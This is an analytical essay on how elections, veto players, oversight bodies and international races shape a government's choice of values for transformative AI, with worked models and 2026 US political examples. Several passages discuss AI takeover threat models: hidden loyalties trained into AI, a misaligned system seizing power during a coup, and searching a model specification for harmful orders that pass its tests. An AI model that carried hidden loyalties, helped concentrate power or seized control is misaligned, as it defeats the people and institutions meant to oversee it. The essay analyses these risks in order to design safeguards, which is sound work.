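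The bomb also has no values of its own, so Truman had to decide when to use it, but not what values to give it or whom it should obey after his death. Constitution writers do make choices of that kind, but they depend on later judges, soldiers and voters to carry them out, and those people can change their minds. A government that wrote the specification for a superintelligence might have power comparable to that of the United States in 1945 while also making lasting choices about values, as the drafters of the US Constitution did in 1787. No past government has had to do both.

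## Do elections make leaders more careful or more hurried?

An elected leader who controlled transformative AI might have only a few years to decide what to do with it before an opponent took over. Some leaders would neglect the decision because its benefits would come long after they left office, while others would hurry to settle it permanently. The main argument that elections improve such decisions is that voters can replace a careless leader and reopen that leader's decisions. Researchers have studied these effects in disaster relief, legislatures and public debt, but hardly at all in decisions about AI, so most of the evidence is by analogy.

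### Benefits that arrive too late to win votes

Suppose a leader faces an election every four years, has an even chance of winning each one, and values only results achieved in office. A benefit 12 years away arrives after three elections, so the leader has a one in eight chance of still being in office and gives the benefit an eighth of its full weight. A benefit 40 years away gets about a thousandth. Most leaders care about more than results achieved in office. One who gave a quarter of the weight to good results whoever was in power would value the 12-year benefit at about a third of its full worth. But even for that leader, careful deliberation about long-run values would use up time now, and nearly all the benefit would go to later generations.

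Voters could correct for this by rewarding leaders who prepare for the future. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they do by matching federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but on average it gained nothing from spending on preparation, such as flood defences.

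Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of damage. More than $7 of that benefit comes within a single election cycle, so delay can't fully explain why voters ignore preparation. Healy and Malhotra suggest several other reasons, such as that relief often arrives as a direct payment, while nobody can see how bad a flood would have been without the new defences.

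A government that deliberated carefully about AI would have the same problem, since voters would never see the mistake it avoided. The comparison has limits, because agencies chose where to spend the money and their reasons may have affected the estimates. Disasters also recur, which gives voters repeated chances to learn, yet Americans who live with wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to pay for preparation.

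Argentina provides cleaner evidence on time horizons because it once used a lottery to decide how long legislators would serve. When democracy returned in 1983, voters chose all 254 members of the lower house at once, but the constitution required half the seats to come up for election every two years. Each party divided its members from each province into two groups, and a public draw in January 1984 gave one group four-year terms and the other two-year terms. *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (Dal Bó and Rossi, 2011) compares the groups during the two years when both were in office.

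The legislators with longer terms worked harder, according to *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians in Argentina*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Legislators with short terms attended 51% of committee meetings, and those with longer terms attended 6.3 percentage points more. The longer-term group also got almost twice as many bills passed. On an index of all the measures, they scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. The gap was 0.46 standard deviations in the Senate, where a second lottery in 2001 gave 71 senators terms of two, four or six years.

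Dal Bó and Rossi think legislators with longer terms worked harder because they had time to benefit from their own work. In an earlier version of the paper, *Term Length and Political Performance* (2008), they report that a bill took an average of 327 days to pass after it was introduced, and that only 25% of the deputies won re-election. Longer terms made less difference to legislators in safe seats, who could expect to stay anyway. The evidence doesn't support the explanation that legislators with short terms were busy campaigning. The gap in the lower house did not widen as the election approached, and senators with six-year terms outworked those with four-year terms when neither group was campaigning.

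These studies measure effort, but a legislator who attends every meeting can still make bad decisions. The longest term was six years, and Dal Bó and Rossi warn that terms of unlimited length might not have the same effect. Still, the lotteries show that officials put more effort into slow work when they expect to be in office when it is finished.

Short-sightedness by itself explains why leaders would neglect long-term values better than it explains why they would rush to fix them permanently. A leader who cared only about results in office might rush out a specification before polling day to have something to announce, but would gain nothing from making it last a thousand years. A leader with strong convictions about the future would have more reason to make it last.

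### Binding the next government

Economists have studied this motive in public debt. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a government that wants low public spending and knows its successor will want more. If the first government cuts taxes and borrows, its successor has less to spend after paying interest. A "stubborn" government, roughly meaning one that cares more about the level of spending than about the waste caused by uneven taxes over time, borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. Spending ends up between the levels the two governments would have chosen.

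Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini published a related model in 1990, in which the parties disagree about what to buy, with one wanting more defence and the other more schools. Each borrows while it holds office, because money it leaves unspent may pay for the other side's priorities. A government borrows more when the parties are further apart and when it is less likely to win again. In Persson and Svensson's model, by contrast, a party that wants high spending borrows less when it expects to lose. Swedish local governments have behaved more as Persson and Svensson predict.

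Debt binds a successor only partly, because a new government can raise taxes or let inflation reduce what it owes. If AI runs the army and the ministries, its specification might leave a successor no such options. The incumbent would have the same motive to bind its successor, but the result might not fall between what the two sides want.

Fear of defeat can also lead to better institutions. Tom Ginsburg argued in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that parties create strong courts as insurance, because a party that expects to lose wants judges who can protect it from the winners. In South Korea in 1987, where no party could be sure of winning, politicians agreed to create a constitutional court that became powerful. In Taiwan, where one party expected to keep power, the court gained authority much more slowly. A leader who expects to lose may therefore try to fix the outcome or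 accept limits on whoever wins.

### When would a leader rush?

A simple calculation shows when fixing the outcome is more attractive. Suppose a leader values a future run on their own values at V and one run on the opponent's at u, and will keep power with probability π. Waiting is then worth πV + (1 − π)u. Locking in now guarantees the leader's own values, but in a hasty version that is worse by h, so it is worth V − h. The leader does better by locking in now if

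h < (1 − π)(V − u).

With V = 100, u = 40 and π = 0.5, waiting is worth 70 and the threshold is 30. The leader would accept losing up to 30% of what a careful version of their own values would be worth to keep the other side from choosing. With V still at 100, the threshold changes with π and u as follows.

| Chance of keeping power | u = 40 | u = 70 | u = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 24 | 8 |
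| 50% | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but guarantees to the loser would probably reduce the temptation, because they raise u. Raising u from 40 to 70 halves every threshold. One guarantee might forbid the AI to help a government persecute its opponents, and another might reserve a share of resources for people with other values. But a leader has to believe the guarantees, which is hard if the winner will command the AI that enforces them.

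The threshold also falls if an attempt to lock in values might fail. Suppose a court or legislature has a 40% chance of stopping the attempt, and the leader would then certainly lose the next election. The attempt is worth 0.6(100 − h) + 0.4 × 40, or 76 − 0.6h. It beats waiting only if h is below 10, compared with 30 when success is certain.

A leader may also misjudge h, the harm from a hasty choice. Someone who is sure of their own values will see little to gain from further thought, so they might estimate h at 5 when it is really 50, and go ahead. And h includes only harms the leader cares about.

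A leader could rush out of a sincere wish to protect democracy rather than selfishness. Suppose a democratic president thinks there is a 10% chance that an autocrat will win the next election and use AI to rule permanently, and values that outcome at −100. If the other possible outcomes are about as good as the president's own, the threshold is 0.1 × 200, or 20.

### What a bad successor could inherit

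A government can also leave its successor a dangerous tool by accident. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, sets out a formal model of how this might happen when officials use AI in public administration. It has three stages:

1. Lawmakers set up safeguards, such as limits on who may use the system and courts that can quickly reverse its decisions.
2. A government acting in good faith brings in AI to save money. To make its decisions defensible, officials translate the law into standard tests that each decision passes or fails.
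3. A successor takes over. With probability δ, the successor is an autocrat.

The autocrat can break the law openly, which good records make easier to detect, or keep redrafting a borderline order until it passes the tests. Suppose each draft has a one in 1,000 chance of both passing and doing lasting damage. With five drafts in each of 20 offices, the autocrat would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With 50 drafts in each office, which AI could easily produce, the chance would be 63%.

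Peterson concludes that standardising the rules helps at first but may later do harm. For example, suppose basic records cut the chance that open abuse succeeds from 50% to 20%, but raise the chance that covert abuse succeeds from 5% to 15%. The chance that at least one succeeds falls from about 53% to 32%. If further standardisation cuts the chance for open abuse only to 15% but raises the chance for covert abuse to 35%, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 45%. Later democratic governments may only partly repair the system, because rebuilding it is expensive.

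The model contains no data, and these illustrative numbers are not Peterson's. He assumes that the government adopting AI suffers at least part of the harm if democracy later fails, that safeguards stay as they were when the AI arrived, and that the law leaves a large grey area. He also treats the chance of an autocratic successor as fixed, although a government's use of AI might affect who wins the next election. He writes about decisions such as who qualifies for a benefit and doesn't discuss what values AI should have. But an AI's model specification is also a written set of tests, so an autocrat might search it in the same way for harmful orders that the AI would obey.

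### What elections can correct

Elections still let voters remove a leader without a war or a coup, which is a large advantage. If a careless leader has an even chance of losing each election, that leader will serve two terms on average. A successor can then consult different advisers and change the specification, unless the first leader has already made this impossible.

Regular elections also make losing easier to accept. After his party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely willing to accept those results", according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). He still had the presidency, and his party could try again in two years. In the calculation above, u is fairly high when a party expects to win about half of all future elections, but u would be much lower if the winners could choose permanent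 values for AI. Both sides would then treat the vote as the last one that mattered, which would weaken an important reason for losers to give up power peacefully.

Candidates also have to win over people with different moral outlooks, so a legislature usually contains more of these outlooks than a leader's office does. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won seats in 2026 range from moderates in conservative states to at least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America. But foreigners, future generations and digital minds have no vote, even if a government's choice affects them most.

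Frequent changes of government also have drawbacks. In *The Optimal Length of Political Terms*, Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada find in a theoretical model that the best term is longer when parties are further apart, because polarised parties reverse policy more and each reversal is disruptive. A country that retrained its AI systems after every election might never find out which values worked well. But some disruptive reversals are worth accepting if the alternative is a permanent mistake.

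Elections may come too rarely. If AI compressed a century of progress into ten years, a four-year term would contain 40 years' worth of change. Voters would get one chance to object to as much change as used to span ten presidential elections.

### Do autocrats take a longer view?

An autocrat who expects to rule for decades has more reason than an elected leader to care about distant results. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a secure ruler gains from the country's future prosperity. A ruler with a 5% chance of losing power each year has a 54% chance of lasting twelve years, compared with one in eight for the elected leader described earlier. But many autocrats are less secure, and at a 20% yearly risk, the chance of lasting twelve years is 7%.

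Losing power is also far worse for an autocrat, who may face prison or death. Suppose such a ruler has a 90% chance of keeping power and assigns losing it a value of −200. The threshold for locking in values is then 0.1 × 300, or 30, the same as for the elected leader with even odds and u = 40. A secure autocrat could be as hurried as a politician facing a close election.

Planning far ahead doesn't help much if nobody can tell the ruler that the plan is wrong. In 1980 China's leaders imposed a one-child policy, influenced partly by population projections that ran a century ahead. They kept it for 35 years, long after birth rates had fallen to levels that worried many demographers. An elected government could have made the same mistake, but its opponents could have campaigned against the policy. An autocrat also answers to fewer people, and would answer to fewer still if AI replaced soldiers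 and officials.

### The 2026 midterms

The American elections of 3 November 2026 offer a limited test of whether voters can reopen decisions about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate as of 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The economy and opinions of Trump mattered most to voters, according to exit polls by CBS News (2026), but AI also mattered. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In another, most voters thought AI did more harm than good (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

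Much of this concern was local. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In an August survey cited in the article, 65% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed general distrust of AI and its makers. A vote against a local data centre is therefore weak evidence of what values the voter thinks an AI should have.

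Public opinion on the pace of AI is more relevant. Rob Wiblin reported after the election that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development. Wiblin favours a slowdown and didn't name the pollsters. If the figures are right, elections currently give American politicians a reason to take more time over AI, the opposite of what the disaster studies would suggest.

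That pressure might not last through a crisis. Wiblin expects a shocking incident to bring angry voters, legislators who know less about AI, and a simple demand such as a ban on superintelligence. He thinks people should draft good laws now, while there is time to think. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that politicians will get more credit for acting after the incident than for preparing laws beforehand.

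The election has already reopened the question of whether federal rules should override state AI laws. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House plan to let them do so temporarily. After the election, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill she had written with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her new version would preserve state laws that offer stronger protections than the bill does, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). It would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

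The election gave Democrats more power to question the administration, but passing such a law will still be difficult. They are four votes short of the 60 they usually need to end debate in the Senate. To override a veto from Trump, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 and 31 more than they have. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) notes that Trump keeps the veto and control of the executive branch until January 2029.

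The weeks before the new Congress meets are a small test of whether departing leaders want to bind their successors. *GOP's lame-duck clock is ticking* (McDaniel and Simon, 2026) reports that Republicans, who know they are about to lose both houses, still have to deal with a defence bill and government funding. In the calculation above, a leader certain to lose would accept any cost of haste up to 60. Yet the most prominent AI proposal for the defence bill, tighter limits on chip exports to China, has the support of both parties' leaders in the House. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a later Congress can repeal almost anything this one passes.

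### The 2028 election

The constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term, so the November 2028 election will bring in a new president. Mesa describes the Democrats as divided over who should lead them into it. With no incumbent running, neither party can be confident of winning, so by the calculation both have a substantial reason to settle matters early.

Suppose Trump cares whether a Republican succeeds him, and the midterms lowered his estimate of that chance from 50% to 35%. With V = 100 and u = 40, his threshold would rise from 30 to 39. Executive orders wouldn't help him much, but long contracts, ownership stakes in AI companies or a treaty would be harder to undo. If the Democrats expect to win in 2028, however, they may refuse a compromise with Trump now and hope to write stronger rules in 2029.

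Waiting makes sense only if the important decisions can wait. Wiblin cites growing evidence that AI could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If that happened and the US government took control soon afterwards, Trump and his appointees would make the first choices. Congress could investigate them but probably not overrule them. If both happened after January 2029, the choices would be made by a president who had campaigned for the job. In 2026 voters cared more about the economy than about AI. If that is still true in 2028, they could give the next president this authority without having heard much about how he or she would use it.

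## Does oversight improve the decision or only slow it?

Between elections, a leader who controlled transformative AI would answer mainly to legislators, judges, auditors and officials. If the leader needs their consent, these overseers can stop a rash choice, but they can also stop a later leader from correcting a bad one. Political scientists have studied this trade-off in ordinary lawmaking, but nobody has yet run a government AI project of this kind, so work on that case consists only of designs and arguments.

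### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before policy can change. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players, when they disagree more with one another, and when each is more united internally. Some veto players, like the US president, House and Senate, get their power from a constitution. Others are parties whose votes keep a coalition in office. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis counts many in the United States and Italy but only one in Britain and Greece.

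In a simple example, a scale from 0 to 100 measures how readily the army's AI obeys the president without anyone else's approval. The current rule is at 40. The president wants 80, the House 60 and the Senate 50, and each accepts any rule closer to its own preference than the current one. The Senate accepts nothing above 60, so all three can agree only on rules between 40 and 60. If the president drafts the proposal, it will be close to 60. A court that wanted 30 and had a veto would block any increase.

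Now suppose an emergency order has already moved the rule to 100. The House and Senate would welcome a large cut, but the president accepts nothing below 60 and, as the drafter, can get exactly 80. The same three veto players protect whichever rule they start with, cautious or dangerous. Tsebelis makes a similar point about public debt, arguing that many veto players preserve high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. He does not judge whether stability is good, because that depends on whether the existing policy is good.

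The first specification for a government's AI would have no earlier version to fall back on, so much depends on what happens if the veto players can't agree. Each of them has real power if the AI stays out of the ministries until they do, but if the leader's draft applies in the meantime, the leader can wait without making concessions.

Tsebelis expects judges and officials to act more independently when legislators can't change the law, and he thinks a presidential system that can't solve its problems may give way to military rule. Too many vetoes over AI might therefore leave the real decisions to whoever interprets its specification, or tempt a leader to ignore the veto players.

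### When do more reviewers help?

Suppose a leader proposes something harmful and irreversible, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing the harm and blocking it. Three independent reviewers would all miss it with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. But if all three rely on one briefing that leaves out the problem half the time, the proposal will pass 50% of the time, the same as with a single reviewer.

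Reviewers also block good proposals. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposals are harmful, any one reviewer can block a proposal, and each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of the good ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful proposals that pass (of 10) | Good proposals blocked (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 | 18 |
| Three independent reviewers | 1.25 | 44 |
| Three who share a briefing about harms but raise separate objections to good proposals | 5 | 44 |

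In the last row, oversight only slows the government down. Replacing one reviewer with three independent ones stops 3.75 more harmful proposals and blocks about 26 more good ones. The change is worthwhile if a harmful proposal does at least seven times as much damage as blocking a good one. An irreversible mistake about values could easily do that much more damage, provided the blocked proposal can be resubmitted next year.

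Adding reviewers may also make each one less careful. If three reviewers each expect the others to find any problem, and each one's chance of catching a harmful proposal falls to 20%, the proposal gets through 51% of the time.

### How AI could remove the need for consent

A veto works only if the leader can't act without the person who holds it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could free a leader from this dependence by replacing soldiers and officials. If a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 98%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance falls to 18%.

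The report describes two further dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one person, either openly or by building in a hidden loyalty during training. A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers. Legislators and judges with weaker systems might not understand what the group was doing until it was too late to stop it.

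Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers and governments agree on rules that bar AI from helping with a coup and require military systems to obey the law. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make it harder to tamper with the models. Several institutions would have access to the best systems, and armed forces would buy AI from more than one developer so that their systems wouldn't all share one hidden loyalty.

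Readers of the report disagreed about how a coup would affect the risk of AI itself taking over. A successful coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, since an AI able to take over a country would have handed it to the person who gave the order. But the plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power, and they could hardly ask other people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. That would make it much easier for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. On this view, a coup attempt mainly reduces the chance that neither the plotters nor the AI takes over.

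The rule about obeying the law is also hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, because both sides usually claim to be following the law. If the AI accepts the interpretation of the president's lawyers, the rule restrains the president very little. If it waits for a court to rule, somebody has to decide what it does in the meantime.

Checks could also weaken without anyone plotting to weaken them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) asks who would control the people who control AI. He describes an unlikely but extreme case in which AI and robots do the work and the fighting, so political and economic elites no longer depend on the rest of the population. They would then have less reason to pay for public education or tolerate democratic institutions. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that a state could become despotic if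 it automated decisions now left to officials' judgment and watched everyone, or could lose the ability to govern if it fell behind private groups with AGI.

### Overseeing a centralised project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make the project safer. Her plan draws on interviews with experts and on practices in nuclear regulation, aviation and car manufacturing.

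Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts legal authority to approve or forbid major steps. Technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would submit one before training a large model, after its initial training, before using it inside the project and before giving it access to more systems. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test.

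Internal auditors would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules themselves could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for this, because ordinary government auditors are unlikely to know enough about AI. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. It would be separate from the people who manage the risks, since anyone who wants the project to continue may be tempted to lower the estimate.

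People have long disputed whether to separate these jobs. In 1983 the National Research Council, writing mainly about hazardous chemicals, called for a clear distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. But it did not recommend separate staff, because they might not talk to one another enough. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify separate teams and suggests weekly joint meetings. In the reviewer calculation, separate teams help because they are less likely to make the same mistake. Joint meetings would spread useful information but could also spread errors.

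Hastings-Woodhouse would let staff take a safety concern to a panel that had to try to resolve it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three reviews such disputes, ideally with nobody from the employee's own chain of command. Fear of retaliation often stops people from using these channels, so Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Szilard's petition against using the atomic bomb reached Stimson's office and went no further, whereas a panel like this would have had to respond.

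However, the plan deals with whether the AI is safe to build and use, and includes little about what it should be for. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful, and she leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her report. Her board could confirm that a model reliably obeyed the president without considering whether it should. Congress could have a similar board review the specification, but that board would need members chosen for more than their technical expertise.

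Who can dismiss the board's members also matters. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. Three members from the same party could win any simple majority vote, but a rule requiring four votes would force them to persuade someone outside it. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026), so a president could probably dismiss a board member who was about to vote no. Internal auditors may be no safer. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

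Congress could make dismissals less useful by requiring training to stop whenever the board lacked four votes in favour. A president who fired the dissenters would then halt the project until the Senate confirmed replacements. The president might still ignore the rule, but would have to do so openly.

### Secrecy

A national AI project would probably keep much of its work secret, at least to stop rivals from stealing the model's weights. Secrecy tends to make reviewers less independent, because they need security clearances, many come from the same few agencies, and they read the same reports. This raises the chance that a harmful proposal gets through, from 12.5% towards 50%. Outsiders can't question plans they don't know about. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the atomic bomb project, so they could not challenge it.

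The American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 shows how secrecy can limit the advice a leader receives. The Central Intelligence Agency's planners did not consult the agency's own analysts on Cuba, and the State Department's intelligence experts were not told about the plan. President Kennedy heard mainly from people who had helped design the operation, which failed within three days.

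But secrecy can give a leader time to think. In October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he kept this from the public for six days. Several advisers, and at first Kennedy himself, leaned towards air strikes. After days of private argument he chose a naval blockade instead. If the news had come out on the first day, he might have felt obliged to act before anyone had argued for a blockade. Secrecy seems to have helped in 1962 because Kennedy brought in people who disagreed and let them argue, whereas in 1961 it did harm because it kept such people out.

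A government can keep some parts of an AI project less secret than others. Hastings-Woodhouse would place research on verifying treaties outside the project's secret core, where foreign experts could contribute. A government could also publish most of the model specification while protecting the weights. A rival who read the specification would learn whom the AI obeyed and what it refused to do, but not how to build it. Some military instructions might have to stay secret because an enemy could exploit them.

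### Can oversight keep up?

Ordinary procedures may be far too slow. Caputo cites a recent American air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page explanation. A project that trained a new model every four months would produce nine in that time.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan partly avoids this problem by making it much easier to stop than to continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as a worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. The staff member would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Only the board could allow training to resume after a serious warning.

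False alarms would cause little delay under this system. If 500 people each had a 0.1% chance of raising one in a given month, the project would stop about six times a year, and at an hour per stop it would lose about six hours of training. Sabotage is a more serious worry, so only senior staff can stop the project for longer.

Urgent warnings can also travel quickly if a government prepares for them. After the United States set up a system for critical intelligence messages in 1959, the time these messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But fast delivery doesn't do much to help judges and legislators understand a warning, which they have to do before they can act on it.

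Caputo thinks AI could help overseers understand experts' decisions. He argues that since the 1880s, American government has needed experts to manage complicated technologies, but their expertise has made their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Lawmakers and judges responded by demanding more records and explanations, which eventually became too long and complicated to be much use. AI could search those records with little effort, explain technical points in plain language and find the assumptions on which a decision depends.

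He proposes new legal rules to go with it. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they used, covering its purpose, tests, updates and performance. If an update changed the system enough to amend the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new public process. Courts would give more weight to decisions from agencies that had audited their AI properly. The rule about updates would be especially useful for long-run values, since retraining can change a model's behavior without changing its specification.

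Caputo also raises the more speculative possibility that researchers will learn to inspect an AI system's reasoning directly. A court can't read an official's mind to check whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one. If it could make that check on an AI system, oversight might become better than it has ever been.

If the court, the legislature and the agency all use the same model, they may share its blind spots, so three reviews may catch no more errors than one. Using systems from different developers would help, although models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes. Finding a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used AI to detect fraudulent firms. Because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings, the department followed up slowly and inconsistently, even after inspectors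 had confirmed that some of the firms didn't exist.

### How much does the ruler's character matter?

Some researchers have approached this question by asking whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to take over the world. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking the human would be worse in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough note. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward selfishness, while developers can train AI to be honest and kind and monitor it much more closely. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely to act out of revenge or sadism.

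The relevant comparison, however, is between the humans and AIs that would actually seize power, rather than between an average person and an average AI. If an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed, while a human who did so would be more likely than most people to be self-obsessed, manipulative or callous. If 2% of potential leaders have such traits to a dangerous degree, and they are ten times as likely as the others to seize power when they get the chance, they would make up about 17% of those who do.

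Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. A ruler who already has total power and great wealth has less to gain from mistreating people, so someone who was ruthless on the way up might behave better afterwards. Future AI systems may also get most of their training from automated tasks that reward efficiency, which might leave them with goals of little value to humans. A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better on average, but neither side has data on takeovers of this kind.

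The evidence is better on how much individual leaders matter under different institutions. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with few constraints on their power, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. Growth is very different from moral values, but the result suggests that institutions limit how much depends on one person's character.

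If AI removed the need for other people's consent, an elected president would resemble the autocrats in that study, and the president's character would matter much more. Voters would have had little chance to judge that character, because they would have seen the president only when other people could still say no.

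## Does competition with rivals rule out careful deliberation?

A leader who accepted every check at home might still refuse to wait for them if a rival government were close behind. Most research on AI races is about whether competition makes developers careless about safety. Hardly anyone has studied its effect on how carefully governments choose values, so most arguments on that question rely on the safety research. The only direct evidence is limited and comes from what American and Chinese officials said and did in 2026.

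### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
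- e is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- Information is what the teams know about capabilities. They may know nobody's, only their own, or everyone's.

The team with the highest capability minus safety level (c − s) wins. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker and more reckless team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Each team picks the best safety level for itself given what the others are doing.

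With μ at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. Extra teams can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams can't tell where they stand, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a stronger reason to cut corners.

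When everyone's capability is known, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would then have only about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth half as much, which is just as good. With an enmity of 1, the same lead buys a safety level of only 0.3.

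The model contains no data, and the teams choose once instead of reacting to one another over years. It is also unclear how many competitors to count. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. However, very few of the 72 could compete at the frontier.

### If governments give up reflection instead of safety

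Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss reflection on values, but we can extend their model to a government that sacrifices it for speed. Let r be the amount of reflection a government completes before it settles on a set of values, and suppose that reflection slows the government down exactly as safety work does.

In the original model, the second team hesitates to cut corners because a disaster would ruin it too. A hasty choice of values is less frightening. A government might think that a future run on the first draft of its own values would still be worth a fraction q of one run on a careful version. If both governments think this, and the rest of the model stays the same, the leader can afford

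r = Δ/e − q/(1 − q),

or r = Δ if that is larger, since a rival can't overtake a leader that spends no more than its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could afford 0.6 when haste was as bad as a disaster (q = 0). It could afford 0.35 if q were 0.2, and only 0.3 if q were 0.5. So competition may reduce reflection more than it reduces safety, because neither side is as afraid of getting values wrong.

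There are also reasons to think that competition leaves room for careful deliberation. Reflection doesn't use many chips, and a legislature can debate a specification while engineers train the model. Much of the thinking can happen years beforehand. Most importantly, a government can keep reflecting after it wins the race, whereas it can't add safety after a disaster. The race forces it to deploy something quickly, but not to make its first specification permanent. A believable promise to keep the specification open to revision might even slow the race, because a rival would have less to fear from losing, which corresponds to a lower e in the model.

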